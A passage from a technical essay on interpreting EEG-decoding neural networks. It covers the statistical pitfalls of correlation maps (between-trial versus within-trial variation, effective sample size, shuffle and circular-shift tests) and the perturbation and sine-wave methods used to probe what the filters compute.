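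The class label should be the recorded class, not the network's prediction, because the prediction is a collider, like x₁ in the two-channel example. If two independent features both raise the score for the left hand, a trial that the network assigns to the left hand despite a low value of one feature probably has a high value of the other. The two features will therefore be negatively correlated among trials assigned to the left hand, although they are uncorrelated in the full recording.

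A correlation within a class also does not prove that the unit computes the feature. A more forceful movement may lower alpha power and increase muscle activity, so a unit that responds only to muscle activity would still correlate with alpha power among left-hand trials. Both signals may also change when the subject starts to move, about a second after the arrow appears, and subtracting the class mean does not remove this change within each trial.

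## Variation within trials and between trials

Subtracting the class means removes one source of shared variation, but others remain. Within a class, a filter's output and alpha power may both be higher in some trials than in others, and both may change during a trial. Schirrmeister and colleagues joined all trials end to end, so their coefficients mix both kinds of variation. They noted that the method could easily be extended to separate the two, but they did not do this in the published maps.

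If a filter measures alpha power, its output should rise and fall with alpha power within a trial. If the output differs only between trials, the difference could have many more explanations, such as the instruction on the screen or an electrode that works loose over an hour.

### Splitting the pooled correlation

Each value in a series is the mean of its trial plus a deviation from that mean. The deviations in a trial add up to zero, so the products of trial means and deviations also add up to zero. The covariance of the two joined series is therefore the covariance of their trial means plus the covariance of their deviations, and each series' variance splits in the same way.

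Let Bᵤ be the share of the output's variance that lies between trials, which is the variance of its trial means divided by its total variance. B_f is the same share for the feature. The trial means of the output then have a standard deviation √Bᵤ times that of the whole series, and the deviations have one √(1 − Bᵤ) times as large. Dividing the covariance by the two total standard deviations gives, for trials of equal length,

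r = √(BᵤB_f) · r_between + √((1 − Bᵤ)(1 − B_f)) · r_within

r_between is the correlation between the trial means, and r_within is the correlation after subtracting each trial's mean from both series. If trials differ in length, the formula still holds as long as the between-trial part weights each trial by its length.

Suppose 60% of the output's variance and 30% of the feature's variance lie between trials, with r_between = 0.7 and r_within = −0.1. The pooled correlation is

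√0.18 × 0.7 + √0.28 × (−0.1) = 0.297 − 0.053 ≈ 0.24

The trial averages of the filter's output and the feature are closely related, but within a trial the output tends to fall slightly when the feature rises. Someone who saw only the correlation of 0.24 would probably conclude instead that the filter follows the feature weakly.

The two weights add up to 1 only if both series have the same between-trial share. If a filter's output is constant within each trial and the feature's between-trial share, B_f, is 0.3, the pooled correlation cannot exceed √0.3, or about 0.55, even if the trial means are perfectly correlated.

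### When the two parts have opposite signs

A filter might respond to gamma power, which rises during a movement while alpha power falls. Within each trial, its output and alpha power then move in opposite directions. If an electrode also works loose during the session, it picks up more noise in every frequency band, and both quantities rise from trial to trial. Three trials with three windows each could look like this:

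| Trial | Alpha power | Filter output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 2, 1 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 5, 4 |
| 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 9, 8, 7 |

The correlation is −1 within every trial and 1 between the trial means. Because 90% of the variance in both series lies between trials, the pooled correlation is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a relationship that holds within every group changes sign when the groups are pooled.

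The two parts can also cancel. *Bats, bugs, and babies* (2025), a paper on causal claims in epidemiology, has a table of invented numbers for sixteen individuals in four groups, in which two variables have a correlation of −0.07 across individuals and 0.998 across group means. Subtracting the group means gives a within-group correlation of −0.94. Two strong but opposing relationships can therefore produce a pooled correlation near zero, and they might also produce a blank cell in a correlation map.

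The classic warning against inferring a correlation at one level from the correlation at another comes from sociology. In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, Robinson (1950) used the 1930 US census to compare correlations across people with correlations across groups of people, which he called ecological correlations. Among residents aged ten or over, about 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a correlation of 0.118 across individuals. But across the states, the percentage of foreign-born residents and the percentage of illiterate residents had a correlation of −0.526. One would expect this if immigrants settled mainly in states where most other people could read.

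Robinson derived the relation between the two kinds of correlation, and his equation is the formula above solved for r_between. The formula also shows how such different results can both be correct. Literacy varies mostly among residents of the same state, so differences between states contribute little to the individual correlation. If 5% of the variance in each variable lay between states, those differences would contribute 0.05 × (−0.526), or about −0.03.

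The correlation also depends on the size of the groups. When Robinson replaced the states with nine larger census divisions, the ecological correlation went from −0.526 to −0.619, and he argued that merging areas generally makes such correlations stronger. An EEG researcher who averaged over runs of 80 trials instead of single trials could likewise expect stronger correlations, but they would be even weaker evidence of what a filter does with two seconds of signal.

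### Repeated-measures correlation

Medical researchers face the same problem when they measure each patient several times. Bland and Altman (1995), in *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations*, analysed 47 paired measurements of intramural pH (the acidity in the wall of an organ) and the pressure of carbon dioxide in the blood, taken from eight subjects. Pooling all the pairs gave a correlation of −0.07, which suggested no relationship.

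They then fitted parallel lines, one per subject, with a common slope but different heights. The slope accounted for a sum of squares of 0.1153 in pH, and 0.3337 remained as scatter around the lines. The within-subject correlation is the square root of the explained proportion, with the sign of the slope. The slope was negative, so the correlation was −√(0.1153/(0.1153 + 0.3337)) = −0.51, and a subject's pH tended to fall when their carbon dioxide rose. The second part of *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations* (1995) gives the correlation between the subjects' means as 0.08, weighted by the number of measurements. The three coefficients fit the formula if about three quarters of the variance in both measurements lay between subjects.

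With trials in place of subjects, this within-subject correlation is r_within. *Repeated Measures Correlation* (Bakdash and Marusich, 2017) provides software for it and an example in which the sign changes between levels. Eleven people each completed four blocks of a visual search task. The correlation between reaction time and accuracy was −0.41 within people, 0.59 between people's averages, and 0.38 when all 44 blocks were pooled. Bakdash and Marusich interpret the negative value as people sacrificing accuracy for speed. But that trade-off would make the slower blocks more accurate and the correlation positive, so the meaning of a sign still needs checking after the levels are separated.

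Their other example shows why the within-trial part is often the better evidence. In 72 people measured twice, about five years apart, age correlated with the volume of part of the cerebellum at −0.39 between people and −0.70 within them. People's brains differ in size for many reasons besides age, and comparing each person with themselves removes those lasting differences. Subtracting trial means likewise removes differences caused by a loose electrode or a drowsy subject, if the condition lasts for the whole trial.

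The within-trial correlation is calculated from the deviations of all trials together, not by averaging the trials' separate coefficients, so trials with large deviations count for more. Adding a different constant to each trial's data doesn't change the result, but rescaling trials by different amounts can, although Bakdash and Marusich state that one can apply a different linear transformation to each participant's data without changing it. Suppose two trials have the same spread, with correlations of 1 and −1. The within-trial correlation is 0, but multiplying the first trial's outputs by three raises it to 0.45. In EEG, a few trials with strong muscle activity could therefore dominate the coefficient, so it is worth repeating the calculation after giving every trial the same standard deviation.

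A small coefficient is also ambiguous, because either slopes near zero or slopes that differ in sign between trials can produce it. For data with varying slopes, Bakdash and Marusich recommend multilevel models, which estimate how much the slope varies. *Correlation Coefficients for a Study with Repeated Measures* (2020) compares several coefficients for repeated measurements, most of them based on such models. For a movement decoder, a simple first check is to calculate r_within separately for each class.

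### Four sources of variation

The between-trial and within-trial parts each split once more. Between trials, there are differences between the class means and differences among trials of the same class. Within trials, there is an average time course, which follows the appearance of the arrow in every trial, and whatever remains after subtracting it. If every trial has the same window positions, the covariances of these four components add up to the total, and the pooled correlation is a sum of four terms:

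r = Σ √(share of output variance × share of feature variance) × correlation

The earlier example, with its pooled correlation of 0.24, could have the following composition:

| Component | Share of output variance | Share of feature variance | Correlation | Contribution to r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class means | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.212 |
| Trials within a class | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.085 |
| Shared time course | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.95 | −0.095 |
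| Remainder | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.042 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.244 |

The negative within-trial correlation is itself a mixture of two opposing relationships. On average, the output and the feature move in opposite directions after the arrow appears, but their deviations from these average courses tend to rise and fall together.

The class means make the largest contribution but are the weakest evidence that the filter follows the feature. With only four classes, two unrelated quantities would have a correlation of at least 0.95, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. A reliable correlation would show that the classes with more alpha power also have higher outputs, which helps describe how a decoder separates the classes. It would not show that the filter follows the feature, because both may simply respond to the instruction.

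Differences among trials of the same class can't come from the instruction, and there are hundreds of trials to compare. If the output is higher in left-hand trials with more alpha power, something other than the label must link the two. It could be alpha power itself, the force of the movement, the subject's alertness or the contact of an electrode. Many of these change slowly over a session, so the trials may provide far fewer than 880 independent comparisons.

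The time course is hardly better evidence than the class means, even though each curve has hundreds of points. The curves are smooth and often have only one main rise or fall after the cue. If both mostly rise, their correlation is strongly positive, and if one rises while the other falls, it is strongly negative, whatever causes the changes. A filter that responds only to the appearance of the arrow could therefore have a time-course correlation near 1 or −1 with alpha power over the motor cortex.

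The remainder consists of the moments when power is unusually high or low for that trial and that time after the cue. A correlation in the remainder is the best observational evidence that a filter computes band power, because neither the instruction nor the usual timing of the response can explain it. This holds only after subtracting the average curve of each class, which also removes the class means. Alpha power falls in movement trials and not at rest, so subtracting a single average curve would leave part of that fall in the data.

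Even then, a burst of jaw activity raises beta and gamma power at the same moment, so correlations with the remainder can't separate features that fluctuate together. A correlation near zero doesn't prove that the filter is insensitive to the feature either, because the filter's output may hardly vary within a trial, particularly in the later layers.

### How the shares change with depth

Each unit's output is compared with power averaged over its receptive field, which lengthens from 48 milliseconds in the first block to 1.76 seconds in the fourth. Averaging smooths out fast changes within a trial but leaves differences between trials intact, so B_f rises with depth even if the network has learned nothing.

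A simple model gives an idea of the size of this effect. In it, power at each instant is the sum of a lasting level for the trial, with a variance of 1, and a fluctuation within the trial, with a variance of 4. The fluctuation's autocorrelation falls exponentially, to 37% after 0.2 seconds. In trials of 4.5 seconds, differences between trials account for 29% of the averaged feature's variance in the first block, 34% in the second, 48% in the third and 80% in the fourth. Without any lasting differences between trials, this share would still rise from 9% in the first block to 56% in the fourth, because the long windows in one trial overlap heavily and their average varies by chance from trial to trial.

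Training also discourages the outputs from varying within a trial. All the training windows cut from a trial have the same label, which Schirrmeister and colleagues intended to force the network to use features present throughout the trial. They also added a term to the training objective that penalises differences between the predictions for neighbouring windows, although this had no significant effect on accuracy. A network that met both requirements perfectly would give a constant prediction during each trial, and all the variance of its final outputs would lie between trials.

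The correlation r between a filter's output and a class label sets a lower limit on Bᵤ, the share of the output's variance that lies between trials. A label doesn't change within a trial, so its between-trial share is 1 and the formula reduces to r = √Bᵤ · r_between. Since r_between can't exceed 1, Bᵤ must be at least r². For example, a filter whose output has a correlation of 0.7 with a label must have at least 49% of its variance between trials. Correlations with the labels rise with depth, so this lower limit rises too.

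These changes can make the pooled correlation grow from layer to layer even when the between-trial and within-trial correlations stay the same. If r_between is 0.7 and r_within is 0.2 in every block, the pooled correlation is 0.32 in an early block with Bᵤ = 0.2 and B_f = 0.29, and 0.62 in a late block with Bᵤ = 0.9 and B_f = 0.8. The differences in the published EEG maps also grew from block to block, and this effect may explain some of that growth. Subtracting the map of an untrained network removes at most the part that comes from longer windows, because an untrained network has not learned from labels to keep its outputs constant within a trial.

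Running standardisation of the input counteracts this trend by dividing each electrode's signal by its standard deviation over roughly the last four seconds. If the strength of the whole signal varies slightly with a period of ten minutes, about 4% of the variation remains after standardisation. With a period of one minute, 39% remains, and with a period of four seconds, 99% remains.

Standardisation can also turn a difference between trials into a change within them. Suppose the power of the whole signal doubles from 1 to 2 at the start of a four-second trial and stays there. The running variance rises from 1 to 1.63 by the end of the trial, so the standardised power falls from 2 to 1.23. The output of a filter that measured standardised power perfectly would therefore fall during the trial, even though the power of the original signal was constant.

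The effect is largest in the later blocks, whose long windows leave mainly the slow variation that standardisation suppresses. The 2017 maps avoid the problem because the team computed them without standardisation. In a study that keeps standardisation, researchers who want to know what a filter computes should derive the feature from the standardised signal, because that is the filter's input.

### Counting independent windows

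The number of values in a joined series is a poor measure of how much evidence it contains. The team gave its networks each trial from 0.5 seconds before the cue to 4 seconds after it, which is 1,125 samples. A window of 441 samples, the receptive field after the fourth block, can start at 685 positions in a trial, so 880 trials give about 600,000 windows. But the whole recording is only as long as about 2,200 of these windows laid end to end, and only two fit within each trial without overlapping, or 1,760 in total.

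Neighbouring windows share 440 of their 441 samples, so their averages are almost identical. Autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with itself k steps later, measures this. For m windows per trial and n in total, a standard approximation for the number of independent pairs is

n_eff = n / [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/m) ρᵤ(k) ρ_f(k)]

where ρᵤ(k) and ρ_f(k) are the autocorrelations of the output and the feature, and the sum runs over all steps k from 1 to m − 1. This number is the effective sample size. If both series are averages of otherwise independent samples over the same window length, each autocorrelation falls in a straight line from 1 to zero at k = 441. The bracket then comes to about 247, and the effective sample size to about 2,400.

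For unrelated series, the standard deviation of the correlation is about 1/√n_eff rather than 1/√n, where n_eff is the effective number of independent pairs. A coefficient of 0.02 would be fifteen standard deviations from zero with 600,000 independent pairs (standard deviation 0.0013), but only about one with 2,400 (standard deviation 0.02). Even 2,400 overstates the number of independent pairs, because brain rhythms persist, so power at one moment predicts power at the next.

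Software won't make this correction automatically. The degrees of freedom used to calculate the P value of a repeated-measures correlation are N(k − 1) − 1 for N subjects with k measurements each. Bakdash and Marusich derive this formula by assuming that measurements of a subject are independent once the subject's own level is removed. With 880 trials in place of subjects, the formula gives 601,919 degrees of freedom for 685 windows per trial and 879 for two separate windows per trial.

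One way to calculate the between-trial part is to replace every value with the mean of its trial, which repeats each mean 685 times. The second part of *Calculating correlation coefficients with repeated observations* recommends this method for weighting subjects correctly, but warns that one must then ignore the P value the computer prints, because its example has 8 observations, not 47.

Pooling repeated measurements from the same subjects can create a significant result. Bland and Altman (1994), in *Correlation, regression, and repeated data*, warn that measurements usually vary much more between subjects than within them. Switzerland Omics summarises their example of 25 measurements from five subjects. The subjects' means had a correlation of −0.67 (P = 0.22). Pooling all 25 measurements gave a weaker correlation of −0.47 but a P value of 0.02, because the test treated the measurements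 as if they came from 25 subjects.

### Slow signals that have nothing to do with each other

Treating each trial as one observation solves the problem of overlapping windows, but consecutive trials are not independent either, because the subject gets tired, the electrode gel dries, and alpha power drifts over minutes. In the High-Gamma Dataset, four-second trials alternate with pauses of three to four seconds, so 880 trials take about 110 minutes, not counting breaks between runs.

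Suppose the trial means of both series drift, with the autocorrelation of each falling to 0.37 at a lag of five minutes. The effective sample size for the trial means is then 110/5, or 22. Even if the two series are unrelated, the correlation between their trial means has a standard deviation of about 0.21, so values around 0.4 are not rare. With between-trial shares of 0.9 and 0.8, a chance correlation of 0.4 between the trial means adds 0.34 to the pooled correlation. Drift can therefore distort the pooled correlation most in the late blocks.

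Correlations between unrelated series that change slowly are called nonsense correlations. More data don't always help. A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step. The correlation between two independent random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long they are. Two straight trends always have a correlation of 1 or −1. If unrelated straight trends make up half the variance of each series and nothing else links the series, the pooled correlation is 0.5 or −0.5.

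Recording new sessions and new subjects therefore helps more than recording more trials in the same session, because there is no reason to expect the drifts in one session to match those in another.

### What different shuffles test

Researchers usually estimate what chance would produce by breaking the link between the two series, recomputing the correlation, and repeating this many times. The resulting values form a null distribution. The P value is the share of these values, counting the observed one, that are at least as extreme as the observed correlation. The test can provide evidence only about the links that the procedure breaks.

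In trial shuffling, the researcher pairs the outputs of each trial with the feature from a randomly chosen trial. This preserves the overlap between windows, so the test correctly accounts for the similarity among the 685 values in each trial. It also preserves the time course, since every trial still starts at the same point relative to the cue. In the example with four components, the null distribution is therefore centred on −0.095, not zero. An observed value of 0.244 would stand out clearly, but possibly only because the outputs and the feature both differ between classes.

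Shuffling trials within each class preserves the class means as well, which moves the centre of the distribution to 0.212 − 0.095 = 0.117. It also preserves any time course specific to the class, because trials only change places with others of the same class. A correlation that stands out from this distribution can't come from the class means or the average response to the cue, so this is a much better test of whether a filter follows a feature.

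Neither kind of shuffling preserves slow drift. Randomizing the trial order turns a gradual change into noise, so chance correlations become smaller than in the actual session. In the example, the correlation among trials of the same class is 0.6. Its standard deviation under shuffling is about 0.034, so 0.6 appears to be almost eighteen standard deviations from zero. If the true effective sample size is 22, it is less than three standard deviations from zero.

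Circular shifts address this. The researcher shifts one series forward by a random amount and moves the samples pushed past the end to the beginning. Each series keeps its drift and autocorrelation, and only the alignment between them changes. However, a shift by an arbitrary number of samples also breaks the alignment with the cue and the classes. The null distribution is therefore centred near zero, and a filter that merely responds to the arrow would pass the test.

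Shifting by whole trials restores the alignment with the cue, but in this dataset very short shifts pair trials of the same class too rarely. *Decoding Movement-Related Brain Activity* reports that each of the four arrows appeared once in every four trials. If the order within each group of four is random, a shift by one trial pairs trials of the same class only one time in sixteen, compared with one time in four for unrelated trials. Shifts of four trials or more don't have this problem.

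The same design can preserve both the classes and the drift. Each group of four trials contains one trial of each class, so the tenth trial of every class falls in the tenth group. Moving every class forward by the same number of its own trials therefore shifts the whole session by that number of groups. This pairs each trial with another of its own class and keeps the slow changes in order.

| Procedure | What it preserves | Centre in the example | Preserves slow drift |
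|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all trials | Shared time course | −0.095 | No |
| Shuffle trials within each class | Class means and time courses | 0.117 | No |
| Shift by a random number of samples | Neither | About 0 | Yes |
| Shift within each class by whole trials | Class means and time courses | 0.117 | Yes |

A circular-shift test is valid only if each series behaves similarly from start to end, so a steady trend can mislead it. If two unrelated series are both rising straight lines, their correlation is 1, while shifting one by a fraction s of its length gives 1 − 6s(1 − s). This is above 0.9 for fewer than 4% of shifts, so the test would wrongly report a significant relationship at the 5% level. Trends therefore have to be removed before the series are shifted.

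The other weakness is that neighbouring shifts give nearly the same result. With 220 trials per class there are 219 possible shifts, but if the drift lasts about five minutes, they provide only about 22 independent comparisons. Data from a single subject would then not support a P value much below 0.05.

### A procedure for separating the sources

For one filter, electrode and frequency band, the split takes only a few lines. Here `x` stands first for the output and then for the feature, with one value for each trial and window position:

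```
for x in (output, feature):
    x      = x minus the mean of its run
    course = mean of x over all trials of the same class,
             at each window position
    level  = mean of (x - course) over each trial's windows
    rest   = x - course - level

for part in (course, level, rest):
    share_u = variance(part of output)  / variance(output)
    share_f = variance(part of feature) / variance(feature)
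    r_part  = correlation of the two parts
    contribution = sqrt(share_u * share_f) * r_part
```

The first step removes drifts from one run to the next. It preserves the class differences because every complete run of 80 trials contains 20 of each class. It won't remove drifts within a run, which lasts about ten minutes, but plotting the trial means in order will show whether any remain. The step may also remove a real relationship if the filter's output follows slow changes in alpha power, so it makes sense to report the results with and without it. The second loop uses the variances of the series after this step.

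The outline combines the class means and the time courses into `course`, because both depend on the instruction and the cue. Correlations in the other two parts, `rest` and `level`, are the evidence that a filter follows the feature beyond the class means and time courses. A correlation in `rest` is more convincing, while one in `level` needs the protection against drift.

To test both, we shift the feature within each class by whole trials, split the series again and record the new correlations. With a drift of about five minutes, the shifts should be at least ten trials of a class in either direction, because shorter shifts preserve part of the original alignment. Each shift should apply to all filters, electrodes and bands at once, so that the largest absolute correlations from the shifts give a threshold for the whole map.

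The last step is to compare subjects. Filters have no fixed order, so the fifth filter in one subject's network needn't correspond to the fifth in another's, and averaging their signed coefficients would be meaningless. One can instead average the absolute correlations over each subject's filters and subtract the average obtained from that subject's shifted data. The subtraction also removes the positive value that absolute correlations have by chance. If there were no relationship, each subject's average would be about as likely to fall below the median of the shifted averages as above it. The probability of all fourteen subjects falling on the same side would then be 2 × (1/2)¹⁴, or about 0.0001, so that result would be far stronger evidence than any one session could provide.

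## Changing the input instead of observing it

If alpha and beta power always rise and fall together in a recording, no calculation on that recording can show which of the two a filter computes. A researcher can separate them by editing the recording, for example raising alpha power while leaving beta power unchanged, and running the network again. Because the trained network has no noise, any difference in its output must come from the edit.

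### Adding noise to the amplitudes

Schirrmeister and colleagues tested their deep network in this way after computing the correlation maps. Their method relies on the Fourier transform, which describes a trial as a sum of steady waves. Each wave has an amplitude and a phase, the point in its cycle at which it starts. The team transformed every training trial, added random noise to the amplitudes, left the phases alone and transformed the result back into voltages. The noise followed a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They repeated this 400 times and correlated the noise at each frequency and electrode with the change in the network's outputs. In outline:

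```
for each repetition and training trial:
    amplitude, phase = fourier(trial)
    noise  = random normal numbers, one per electrode and frequency
    edited = inverse_fourier(amplitude + noise, phase)
    change = scores(edited) - scores(trial)

for each electrode e, frequency k and class c:
    map[e, k, c] = pearson(noise[e, k], change[c])
```

The result is a perturbation correlation. If it is positive for the rest class and a 10 Hz wave at some electrode, strengthening that wave tends to raise the network's score for rest.

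The scores are the four numbers that the network produces before the softmax, which turns them into probabilities. Probabilities hardly change once the network is confident. If three scores are 0 and the fourth rises from 5 to 6, its probability rises only from 0.980 to 0.993. However, an edit that raises all four scores equally leaves the probabilities unchanged, so one has to compare the score changes across classes before concluding that an edit affects the decision.

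The team could alter all the amplitudes at once because the noise at each frequency is independent of the noise at the others. Suppose small changes in alpha, beta and gamma amplitude change a score by 3, 0 and −4 times their size. Dividing each effect by √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5 gives the perturbation correlations, 0.6, 0 and −0.8. The correlation for beta is zero even if alpha and beta amplitude were almost identical throughout the recording. Slow drift can't produce a false correlation either, because a computer draws new noise for every repetition.

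With independent noise, the squares of the coefficients for one output add up to at most 1. The coefficients therefore shrink as more amplitudes are altered, and in EEG there are tens of thousands, so a small perturbation correlation doesn't necessarily indicate a weak effect.

Tiny, carefully chosen changes to an input can make a network misclassify it, so the team checked that their noise did not. On the altered training trials, accuracy stayed above 99.5% of its original level for every subject. This fits the small size of the edits. If the signals have a variance of 1 and the transform is the usual unscaled one, a typical amplitude in a trial of 1,125 samples is about 30, and the noise changes it by roughly 3%. Since the edits almost never changed the network's decision, the maps describe small changes in the scores, and larger changes in amplitude could have different effects.

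### What the perturbation maps showed

Averaging the absolute correlations over classes and electrodes gave a frequency profile with clear peaks in the alpha, beta and gamma bands. The accuracy of decoders that used CSP in one narrow band at a time had similar peaks. The network was therefore most sensitive at the frequencies where band power separates the movements well.

The directions of the effects also matched the changes in band power that the team had found in its recordings. Raising alpha or beta amplitude tended to raise the score for rest, while raising gamma amplitude lowered it. Raising gamma amplitude on the side of the head opposite a hand raised the score for that hand. Lowering alpha amplitude over the hand area on the left side of the head raised the score for the right hand.

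The gamma maps for hand movements were more sharply localised than the maps of gamma power against movement class. One possible reason is that electrical activity spreads through the head, so gamma power changes with the movement at many electrodes, but the network may need only a few of them.

Schirrmeister and colleagues urged care in drawing conclusions about the brain from the maps, because the maps describe the network's behaviour. As the noise-cancelling weights showed, a network can respond to an electrode whose power is the same in every class. The maps support the claim that the network uses the amplitudes, because changing them affects the class scores, but they don't show which filters produce the effect.

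Tang and Zhang (2020), in *Conditional Adversarial Domain Adaptation Neural Network for Motor Imagery EEG Decoding*, applied the method to a different network on the same dataset. This network learned from the labelled trials of other subjects and reached an accuracy of 95.3%. The signs in the gamma maps were again opposite to those in the alpha and beta maps, so the pattern does not depend on one architecture. Tang and Zhang concluded that the maps reflect the reliability of their model. The maps don't establish this, because they cover only 7 to 31 Hz and 71 to 91 Hz, and a network that also relied on slow eye signals could produce the same maps.

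The method doesn't find peaks in every network. Behncke, Schirrmeister and colleagues (2017), in *The signature of robot action success in EEG signals*, trained the same kind of network on recordings of people watching a robot succeed or fail at pouring a drink or picking up a ball. The frequency maps looked noisy. Noisy maps were plausible because, in the ball experiment, the band-power decoder did no better than chance, while a decoder that used the voltages directly did better. But the team made only 30 repetitions instead of 400. For the same number of trials, this makes the chance scatter about 3.7 times as wide, so some of the noise may have come from the procedure.

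Behncke and colleagues then added noise to the voltages instead of the amplitudes. For the pouring videos, the network was most sensitive to voltages at the back of the head about 3.1 and 3.7 seconds after the video began. For the ball videos, the sensitivity started abruptly at about 4.75 seconds, when viewers could first tell whether the robot would succeed. Testing amplitudes alone would not have shown this timing.

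### Following amplitude and phase through the layers

Hartmann and colleagues measured changes in the filters' outputs instead of the class scores, so their method tests what the filters compute. They averaged the change in output over all units of a filter, correlated it with the change in amplitude, and averaged the absolute correlations over filters, electrodes and subjects. They multiplied each amplitude by a random factor close to 1 instead of adding noise, so that strong and weak frequencies changed by similar percentages.

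The average absolute correlations of around 0.003 are not evidence of a weak effect, because the limit on the squared coefficients keeps them small. A four-second trial at 250 samples per second has 501 frequencies, which makes 64,128 amplitudes for 128 electrodes. With that many amplitudes, the average absolute correlation can't exceed 1/√64,128, or about 0.004, except by chance.

To test sensitivity to phase, the team shifted the phase of each frequency by a random amount, using the same shift at every electrode. A filter that detects the peaks of a wave produces pulses in time with the wave, so a shift moves the pulses but may leave the average output unchanged. The team therefore correlated the filter's outputs before and after the shift, then correlated this measure of agreement with the shift. Equal shifts forwards and backwards reduce the agreement equally, so a linear correlation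 with the signed shift would be about zero even for a filter that depends entirely on phase. Using the size of the shift avoids this problem.

Sensitivity shifted from phase in the early layers to amplitude in the later ones, at a different layer for each band. Sensitivity to phase vanished in layer 2 for high gamma, layer 3 for beta and layer 4 for alpha, and sensitivity to amplitude levelled off in the same layers. (The four layers are the convolutions of the four blocks, excluding the initial ten-sample filters.) The result for high gamma held in all fourteen subjects. In four of them, sensitivity to alpha phase had already vanished in layer 3.

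Hartmann and colleagues interpret this as a specialisation of the layers to the classical EEG bands, and suggest that one convolutional layer per band might be a natural design. But the pooling steps could produce the same sequence. If a signal treats peaks and troughs alike, it repeats every half cycle, so pooling over at least half a cycle removes most of its dependence on phase. The network's pooling regions cover 3, 9 and 27 samples:

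| Layer | Pooling region just before it | Band that loses phase sensitivity | Half a cycle at the band's lower edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 ms | High gamma (50–100 Hz) | 10 ms |
| 3 | 36 ms | Beta (13–30 Hz) | 38 ms |
| 4 | 108 ms | Alpha (7–13 Hz) | 71 ms |

Each pooling step is about long enough for one more band. This match suggests that the sequence depends at least partly on the designers' choice, made before training, to pool over three values. Running the test on an untrained network, or on a trained one with different pooling lengths, would settle this, but the study describes neither.

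The phase test also changes when the signal's amplitude peaks. Waves of 9.5 and 10.5 Hz reinforce each other once a second, and shifting one of them by half a cycle moves this burst by half a second. A filter that follows the alpha envelope over short windows would therefore also seem sensitive to phase.

### How the network could measure power without squaring

Hartmann and colleagues also took the top 10% of each filter's outputs, with at most one from each trial, and fitted a sine wave to the input windows that produced them. In layer 1, the phases of the fitted alpha and beta waves formed two clusters half a cycle apart, as expected if some filters detect peaks and others detect troughs.

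This arrangement would let the network approximate power although it has no squaring step. If one filter outputs x and another −x, applying the exponential linear unit to both and adding the results gives

|x| + e^(−|x|) − 1.

For small x this is close to x²/2, and for large x it is close to |x| − 1, so a pair of such filters measures something between power and amplitude. This calculation shows what such filters could do and isn't a finding of the study. A Fourier transform instead uses waves a quarter of a cycle apart, and the sum of their squares is steady. The sum from the opposed pair rises and falls twice per cycle, so the network has to pool it over time.

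In layer 4, the windows hardly resembled simple sine waves any more. Some started nearly flat and then showed a growing oscillation, and others had the arch shape of the rhythm over the motor cortex. A growing rhythm and a fading one can have the same mean squared envelope, so a filter that distinguished them would compute something band power can't describe. The evidence is preliminary, because the team identified these patterns by eye from plots of one randomly chosen filter per subject and layer.

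### Pure sine waves as test inputs

A researcher can also replace the recording with an artificial signal. Bresch, Großekathöfer and Garcia-Molina (2018), in *Recurrent Deep Neural Networks for Real-Time Sleep Stage Classification*, built a network that assigns sleep stages to 30-second windows of single-electrode EEG. Its three convolutional layers are followed by recurrent layers that combine information from successive windows. To see what the convolutional layers extract, the researchers fed in pure sine waves from 0.5 to 50 Hz, in steps of 0.5 Hz, and recorded the 128 outputs of the last convolutional layer.

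Different outputs responded to different frequency bands. The test is quick, and its results are easy to interpret because only one frequency is present at a time. The 128 outputs come from only 32 filters, each applied at four positions. A steady wave looks much the same at every position, so each filter's four outputs are similar.

Every wave had a peak-to-peak amplitude of 50 microvolts, the average amplitude of sleep EEG. That average is for the whole signal, which consists mostly of slow waves. A 35 Hz wave of this size would be extraordinary in a sleeping person. Bresch and colleagues had also filtered frequencies above 40 Hz out of their recordings, so the training data contained almost nothing like the fastest test waves. The network receives 100 samples per second, which is only two per cycle of a 50 Hz wave, so the wave can appear at full strength or as a flat line depending on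 where the samples fall.

Responses to single waves also don't predict the response to a mixture. Suppose a unit outputs zero unless its input exceeds 1.5. Two waves with a height of 1 produce no output separately, but their sum does whenever their peaks coincide. Sine waves can therefore show which frequencies a filter is able to respond to, but not what it responds to in a real recording, where all frequencies are present.

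### Edits that no recording could contain

Adding noise to real trials keeps the input much closer to the training data, but the edited trials are still unusual. Real alpha activity spreads to many neighbouring electrodes, while independent noise may raise alpha power at one electrode and lower it at the next. Changing one Fourier amplitude also strengthens or weakens a steady wave throughout the trial, whereas the real alpha rhythm weakens when the movement starts. If the added noise is negative and larger in size than the original amplitude, the sum is negative, which turns the wave upside down and so changes its phase.

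Edits that follow the way signals naturally spread across the scalp would be more realistic, but they would no longer show what each electrode contributes. Independent edits are better for finding out what the network computes from each input, while coordinated edits are better for predicting how it would respond to a real change in the brain.

Some edits make the input inconsistent. *Beyond Flattened Tokens* (2026) describes a network that cuts each four-second trial into 500-millisecond patches starting every 50 milliseconds, so most moments appear in ten patches. To test which times matter, the study set one patch to zero and left the overlapping patches unchanged. The edited input therefore had conflicting values for the same moment, zero in one patch and the recorded voltage in the others. A small effect would also be hard to interpret, because nearly everything in the deleted patch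 remains in the others. When the study shuffled the class labels as a control, the patterns disappeared, so the editing procedure alone could not have produced them.

Another control tests the transform itself. *A spectral audit framework reveals task-dependent aperiodic reliance* (2026) edits the amplitudes of raw EEG while keeping the phases, and compares the results with a sham reconstruction, a signal that goes through the same transforms but keeps its original spectrum. If the sham changes the network's output, the procedure has a fault. An alpha-band edit changes both the narrow alpha peak and the broad background beneath it, and a filter that responds to alpha-band power could depend on either. The audit therefore uses separate edits, one that removes narrow peaks from the spectrum and another that flattens the background.

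A network can classify a strange input correctly, so high accuracy on edited trials doesn't prove that they are realistic. Training a separate classifier to tell edited trials from real ones would be more informative. If that classifier succeeds easily, the edited trials are outside the range of the network's normal inputs.

### Effects that cancel or stay hidden

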